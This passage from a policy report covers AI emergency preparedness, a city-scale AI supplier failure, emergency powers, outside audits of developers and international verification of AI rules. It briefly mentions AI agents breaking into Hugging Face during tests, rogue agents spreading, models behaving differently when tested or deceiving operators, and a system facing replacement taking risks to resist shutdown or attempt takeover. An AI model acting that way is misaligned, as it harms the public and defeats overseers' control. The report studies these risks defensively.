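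| European Union | Mainly member states, with coordination in Brussels | None published; a plan for cyber crises dates from June 2025 | RAND's, with German, Dutch and French officials, published in July 2026 |
| Australia | The cybersecurity minister for cyber incidents; no clear lead for other AI emergencies | None as of February 2026 | The Strategist recommends adding AI to the national programme |

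In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention risks from AI, and proposed a dedicated preparedness unit, a hotline staffed by specialists and regular drills. The think tank CNAS (November 2025) argued that the Trump administration's preference for innovation over regulation did not remove the need to prepare. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

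The American exercises have at least introduced participants to one another. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes how the agency tested a draft of its playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. But CISA's playbook is about sharing information and includes no guidance for governors on when to close a road or shut off a pump.

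In Britain, it is now less clear who would lead in an emergency. In July, peers challenged the government over the break-up of DSIT, the department that had led on AI (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Every emergency contact list that includes DSIT therefore needs checking. In September, the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). If so, it is even more important that British services can run without AI.

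Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 places AI incidents within the country's existing crisis framework. The Strategist warns that officials may treat them as cyber incidents by default, which Australia defines as events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, no system has been breached, and the cyber plan would call in the wrong people to respond.

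The argument is right about weapons but weaker for other emergencies. The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in, and an existing cyber plan would have suited it fairly well. Governments could probably cover most cases by adding a few pages to that plan, listing the developers' emergency numbers, the officials who may order a restriction, and the essential services that depend on each major AI supplier.

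### A city-scale failure, hour by hour

Suppose an English city uses AI agents from one supplier to rank ambulance calls, time traffic lights and schedule water pumps. At 7 a.m. on a weekday, the supplier sends out a faulty update. This scenario is hypothetical, but the roles in it follow England's existing emergency arrangements.

| Time | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 7:20 a.m. | Lights on several main roads stay red | Council engineers assume a local fault and switch them to fixed timings |
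| 7:45 a.m. | A clinician sees that the system has ranked two heart attacks as minor | The ambulance service ignores the rankings, and clinicians prioritise calls themselves |
| 8:00 a.m. | Water pressure falls in two districts; an engineer realises that all three services share a supplier | The ambulance service declares a major incident; a senior police officer chairs a group from all the services |
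| 8:15 a.m. | Nobody knows whether this is a fault or an attack | The group asks every local user of the agents to remove their permission to act and to save the logs |
| 8:30 a.m. | Rumours spread | The chair speaks on local radio, and the government sends an alert to phones in the city |
| 10:00 a.m. | A fake recording of the chair claims that the water is poisoned | The chair denies it live on the radio, and the water company explains what it has checked |
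| 1:00 p.m. | All the pumps are on manual control; the supplier blames its update but can't rule out tampering | The restrictions stay; the National Cyber Security Centre helps to examine the update |
| 6:00 p.m. | Specialists confirm the fault and find no intrusion | The supplier removes the update; the agents may give advice but not act |
| 6:00 p.m. next day | The advice has been sound for 24 hours | The group restores the traffic lights first and the ambulance rankings last, then ends the major incident |

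People take over the ranking of ambulance calls first, because a wrong ranking can kill someone within minutes. Traffic lights on the routes to hospitals come next, since ambulances need them. The water pumps can wait longer because the reservoirs hold a supply, but crews still have to set out early.

The ambulance service also needs more staff. If it normally receives 80 calls an hour and a clinician takes six minutes to prioritise each call, eight clinicians can keep up. If calls rise by 40%, as they did during San Francisco's power cut, the service needs 12. A city that has done this calculation beforehand can ask its hospitals for four more clinicians at 8 a.m., before a queue forms.

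The first public message should be short and contain only what officials know. It might say that some traffic and ambulance systems are faulty, that people should avoid driving and call 999 only in an emergency, and that the next update will be on local radio at 9:30. Officials shouldn't blame hackers, and they shouldn't promise that the water is safe until someone has checked. Broadcasting updates at fixed times and in a familiar voice makes fake messages easier to recognise, though some people will still believe them.

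Phone alerts reach people who haven't signed up for them, but they need working phone masts. Battery radios work without those masts, and police officers can take printed notices to stations and supermarkets. Shamir and colleagues found that officials considered specific, practical advice for the most exposed groups more useful than a broad warning or silence. Here, the water company should phone hospitals and care homes directly, since dialysis staff need to know about falling water pressure before everyone else.

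The city ends its restrictions when specialists understand the fault, staff have cleared any backlog and the system has given sound advice for a full day. The manager of each service should be able to refuse the restart. The group's requests should lapse after 48 hours unless the group renews them, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent because the group has stopped meeting.

### Emergency powers and their abuse

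The group in this example can coordinate its members, but it can't force a private company to switch off its agents. If a company refused, ministers might turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general law on emergency powers. The Act covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to water, transport, communications and health services. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic, so it is untested whether they could compel a foreign developer to withdraw a model.

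The case against stronger emergency powers is that governments misuse the ones they have. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections. A government that could restrict communications because of a "rogue AI" would have a new excuse for shutdowns, and the public would struggle to check whether the AI was really out of control.

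Britain's current proposals show how safeguards can weaken. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers want the power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's technology without publicly naming the supplier. They would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. Secrecy could stop attackers from learning where a network is weak, but it could also let a minister punish a company for political reasons without outsiders finding out. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to the breadth of another proposed clause, which would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

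The think tank Chatham House proposes emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions set in advance. Governments could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to scrutiny, limits set by the courts and strict transparency. Setting the conditions in advance is a good idea because it stops ministers from inventing an emergency for their own benefit. Activating every power automatically is riskier, because a false alarm or an ordinary storm could meet the conditions. Instead, when the conditions are met, officials could be required to convene and companies to hand over data, while any restriction would still need a named minister's signature.

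The Civil Contingencies Act contains most of the other protections people ask for. Emergency regulations must be proportionate and expire after 30 days at most. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Courts can strike them down. Sobel's amendment on data centres also requires a report to Parliament within seven days, but a report alone doesn't end an order that Parliament opposes.

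Each safeguard has a weakness. Frightened legislators may approve almost anything, and courts can be slow or cautious. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't suspend the internet in Kashmir indefinitely and had to publish its orders, yet high-speed mobile internet didn't fully return until February 2021. Automatic expiry is the most dependable safeguard because it works even when nobody challenges the government, provided that the government must publish new reasons for each renewal.

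Lawmakers should also keep powers over AI systems separate from powers over speech. Switching off a faulty pump-scheduling agent doesn't require the authority to delete posts about the water supply. Officials can answer a fake recording with a correction. If they delete messages during an emergency, people will have less reason to believe that correction.

### Is general resilience more important than a plan for rogue AI?

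Gruetzemacher argues that governments should invest heavily in resilience, including society's ability to survive its own emergency measures. Leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown when it is needed if they know that people will still have food, medicine and heating. Resilience also avoids the political fight over slowing AI development. The spending is useful even if no AI ever goes rogue, because stored water and manual controls also help a city cope with storms and criminal hackers.

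Participants in RAND's American exercises partly agreed. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario, so the country would have to build its defences beforehand. But their priorities included faster technical analysis and a detailed response plan as well as stronger infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easy looks optimistic. According to the same paper, no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and it is unclear which organisation could manage the security work. Reservoirs and spare power lines are expensive, and voters rarely notice when a disaster is averted.

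The paper also suggests that resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. This depends on the system weighing its chances as a cautious human enemy would. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system expecting to be replaced might take large risks, in which case deterrence would be weakest when people were about to switch it off.

Others want to build resilience by depending less on foreign suppliers. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" and that public bodies should buy British technology first. His company would benefit from such a policy. Using a British supplier would reduce exposure to an American order like the one in June, but it would not have prevented the failure in the city example.

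Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The companies' planning seems to focus mainly on educating members of Congress about the laws that might follow. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but this is only their opinion. OpenAI said that it doesn't treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

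A city can list which services share an AI supplier, test the manual controls, agree who speaks on the radio and hold one exercise at night within a few months and for very little money, so these steps should come first. Stronger infrastructure would probably save more lives in the long run, but if the insiders are right, there is no time to build reservoirs.

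## Checking developers from outside and agreeing rules between countries

A city can rehearse for the failure of its AI systems, but it can't tell beforehand whether the model behind them is dangerous. The developer's employees have the best evidence, but the developer earns money by releasing the model. Outside checks let other people see that evidence. Most of these checks are currently voluntary, and governments disagree about whether the law should require them.

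### What an outsider can examine

| What the outsider examines | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities, and safeguards that fail under attack | Rare behaviour, or a model that acts differently when it recognises a test |
| Records, such as logs and internal test results | Incidents that the company overlooked or kept quiet about | Anything the company never recorded |
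| Safety plans | Missing procedures and vague limits | Whether staff follow the plan |
| Staff, in confidential interviews | Ignored warnings, or pressure to release a model early | What employees don't know or are afraid to say |

Testing a model, auditing its developer and placing experts inside the company reveal different things. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that can break into a corporate network by itself. A tester tries to make the model do it. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether the decision to release kept to the promise. An expert who works at the developer for months might hear engineers say that the test is too easy before anyone has written that down.

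Testers need a version of the model without its safeguards, because the safeguards in the public version may hide what the model can do. Auditors need a standard specific enough that a company can fail it. Embedded experts need rules that keep them from becoming too friendly with the companies they work in. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, and critics have accused some examiners of deferring to the bankers. A fixed term and a ban on joining the company afterwards would reduce that risk.

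Even thorough testing before release cannot rule out rare misconduct. If testers run 3,000 independent tasks and see no serious misconduct, the rule of thumb from the Utah example puts the true rate below about one in 1,000. A model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave 1,000 times a day. Testing just before release can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, some on an unreleased prototype.

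### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before public release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities, decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and write a voluntary framework for developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies planning a release to allow up to 30 days for government access.

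An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question directly affects Britain, because its AI Security Institute tests American models. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

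Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding the rules on who must take the tests and what happens afterwards. The tests also focus on hacking, so a model that deceives its operators could do well on them.

### Voluntary cooperation or a licence in practice?

On paper, the scheme is voluntary, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. The order expressly states that it does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order's opening lines, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reject "overly burdensome regulation".

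Conner argues that the result is nonetheless a licensing system in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Any developer that saw this will hesitate to refuse early access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes the point more mildly, calling the order "voluntary in form".

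The government has something closer to a veto than a licensing power, and it can use it before or after a release. Anthropic needed no permit and had already launched one of the models when the government stepped in. A veto could be worse for a developer than licensing, because a licensing law would normally publish its criteria, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal.

Critics disagree on what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides the framework for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Congress could address both complaints by passing a law that requires developers to submit their models and limits what officials may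 do with the results.

Such a law might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. In a similar case in 1965, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to decide quickly, justify any ban and let a court review it promptly. Those conditions would also suit AI models, and the order against Anthropic met few of them.

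The strongest argument for compulsory checks is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a disaster. The strongest objection is that officials can be slow, wrong or vindictive, and delays also hold back models that would help people repair security flaws. A short, fixed review period would limit the harm from delay, since the developer could go ahead if officials hadn't found a specific danger by the deadline.

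Some developers want federal rules too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a proposal OpenAI published in June that would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. A company may prefer one national law to many different state laws whether or not the national law makes anyone safer, so its support is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

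After the summer's incidents, the administration sought a written promise from AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI, because that is Trump's preferred name for it.

The Accord is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its "four layers of controls and auditing" involve outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the Accord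 "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| What the company should do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
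| Engage an auditor from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July intrusions fit that description. The order of the deadlines is odd, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no minimum standard to audit against for a month. The standards are also internal, so a company could pass by setting itself a low one. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline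 for finishing.

The government may still ask for more. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to consider how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Basu points out that the Accord itself mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If the task force recommends any, it will probably do so after the companies have settled on their own standards, which may then become the starting point for the law.

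### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year amid accounting fraud. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. The deadlines announced in December did not come with a comparable board for AI auditors.

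An evaluator's client may also control what the public reads. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, said on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Anthropic may have had sound security reasons, but readers of a redacted report can't judge whether it did. The evaluator could give the government a complete copy and explain in the public version why each passage was removed.

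Public bodies also struggle with independence. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models, so it relies on developers to give it access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that the head of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls this "a clear conflict of interest".

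The British institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On that budget, it will struggle to hire people whom the developers also want.

A better arrangement would have a regulator choose each company's auditor from an approved list and pay for the work with a levy on all large developers. The law would guarantee auditors access to models, records and staff. The regulator would still struggle to find enough qualified people who have never worked for one of the companies, so it would need rules on how long former employees must wait before auditing an old employer.

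### What the EU requires

The EU has gone further than either the United States or Britain, because its duties are already law. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
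- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its equipment against attack.

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this. A developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it would accept and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. It has to consider four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show the AI Office that they comply in some other way.

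The developer does most of this assessment itself, so the AI Office's power to check the work matters. If the documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model directly, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the model, including its source code. Self-assessment works only if inspections are frequent enough for a developer to expect one.

### Britain's warning and Burnham's plan

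On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the pace of AI development. They were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, according to the institute's page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne's transcript reproduces both.

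The letter reports that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. How far this will go is "highly uncertain", including whether AI will ever be able to design better successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

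Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This doesn't mean the techniques will fail, but aviation regulators require evidence that an airliner is safe before they let it carry passengers.

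Burnham went a little further than the passages he read out. The official record, the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows that Burnham himself said recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", though news reports attributed these words to the letter. He also mentioned a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled. That attack is a reason to strengthen computer security, but it doesn't show that AI is escaping human control, because it involved people using AI as a weapon.

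Burnham proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies.
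4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third is the easiest to turn into a rule, since a law could specify who gets access and to what. The first still needs a measurable standard. For example, developers might have to show in a drill that they can notice and stop a misbehaving agent before it could do serious harm.

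Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which may help settle who leads on AI now that the department that used to do so has been broken up. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami under America's current presidency of the group.

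None of this yet requires developers to do anything. Hits Radio reports that British officials have threatened to legislate if companies aren't transparent (*Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne's committee that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". The committee has been looking at whether companies should have to submit their models for independent testing. In October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four large developers (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

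### Law, promise or proposal

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Law | The AI Office can fine it or restrict the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of meeting that duty | It must show compliance another way |
| US government access before release | Voluntary framework under an executive order | No penalty in the order, but the government has other powers, such as export controls |
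| White House Accord and its deadlines | Promise by six companies | Mainly bad publicity |
| Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Nothing yet; ministers have threatened a law |
| Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Proposals | Not applicable |

### The case against international rules

Burnham's plan needs the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, but President Trump opposes the idea. In September he told the United Nations that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, Hits Radio reported. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". According to ABC News, he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

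A serious argument for this position is that if American companies accept limits and Chinese companies don't, the limits could give a rival government an advantage without making anyone safer. International bodies can also be slow, and some of their members might use safety rules to hold back competitors or obtain their secrets.

But Trump accepts some outside control. About a week after his speech, he signed an accord that calls for independent auditors, and his administration had already forced a company to withdraw its models worldwide. He mostly objects to other countries having a say. Countries could still agree on a common testing standard, with each government enforcing it on its own companies.

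Chatham House has raised a different worry, that alarm about AI may entrench American companies. Governments that think only a few firms understand the danger may rely on those firms to write the rules, and the cost of compliance can then keep out competitors. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a developer with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a small company might build a dangerous model. It would be better to exempt any model that a cheap test shows to lack dangerous abilities.

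Dependence on American companies may also limit what Britain is willing to say. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, support a plan led by Norway and Finland for global rules on AI. As of September, Britain had not joined. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said this was partly because the AI Security Institute gives Britain special access to American models. He still thought Britain should sign and then help broker an agreement with the United States. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, wants to go much further, with a treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and an international agency for AI safety.

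### What countries have already agreed

Governments have signed several agreements on AI, though few of them bind anyone.

| Agreement | What it contains | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognise serious risks from the most capable AI and agree to cooperate | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024 | Members protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI; national defence is outside its scope | Yes, for countries that ratify it |
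| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution on AI governance, 2025 | Creates a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments | No |

The nuclear statement matters because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a danger that neither wanted to risk, even though their countries compete fiercely over AI. But it is very narrow, since both countries can still use AI to detect an attack or advise a president. A more useful version would also require evidence from outside the AI system, like the evidence Stanislav Petrov had in 1983.

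### How could anyone verify compliance?

Nobody outside can confirm that the United States and China are keeping their promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Satellite photos can show a missile silo but not whether software or a person controls the launch, and neither country will show a rival its command system. The promise is still somewhat credible, because a leader has little to gain from handing the decision to software.

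A limit on training very large models would be easier to check, because the work needs so many chips. Suppose a country agrees not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the others, and that one chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The training would take about 96 days with 30,000 such chips, but 79 years with 100 chips in a basement. A cheater would therefore need a large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide from satellites. Governments could also ask chip makers to record where they send their most powerful chips.

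Once inspectors have found a data centre, they would still have to go inside to learn what its chips are doing. They could ask the operator to repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training and check the result against its records. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and uses one of them for a secret project that lasts a year. Inspectors who visit ten at random every three months would have a 59% chance of visiting that one at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). Records of electricity use and tips from employees could improve those odds considerably.

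Countries will worry that inspectors might steal secrets. The treaty that bans chemical weapons addresses this through "managed access," which lets the host cover sensitive equipment while showing inspectors enough to settle their suspicions. AI inspectors could run approved tests on a model without being able to copy its weights. The chemical treaty also allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member is known to have used that right since the treaty took effect in 1997, perhaps because accusing another country is politically risky. An AI treaty that relied on such demands could have the same problem. Routine inspections avoid it because no country has to accuse another.

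Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below the limit. Countries would have to either test what models can do or keep lowering the limit, which would subject many more companies to the rules. A limit on training would also not stop anyone from running a copy of an existing model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

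Burnham's second guardrail, on reporting incidents, would need much less intrusive checks. Governments could agree to warn each other within a day when a model attacks a system in another country. The victim would often discover the attack anyway, as Hugging Face did, so a government that kept quiet would risk being found out.
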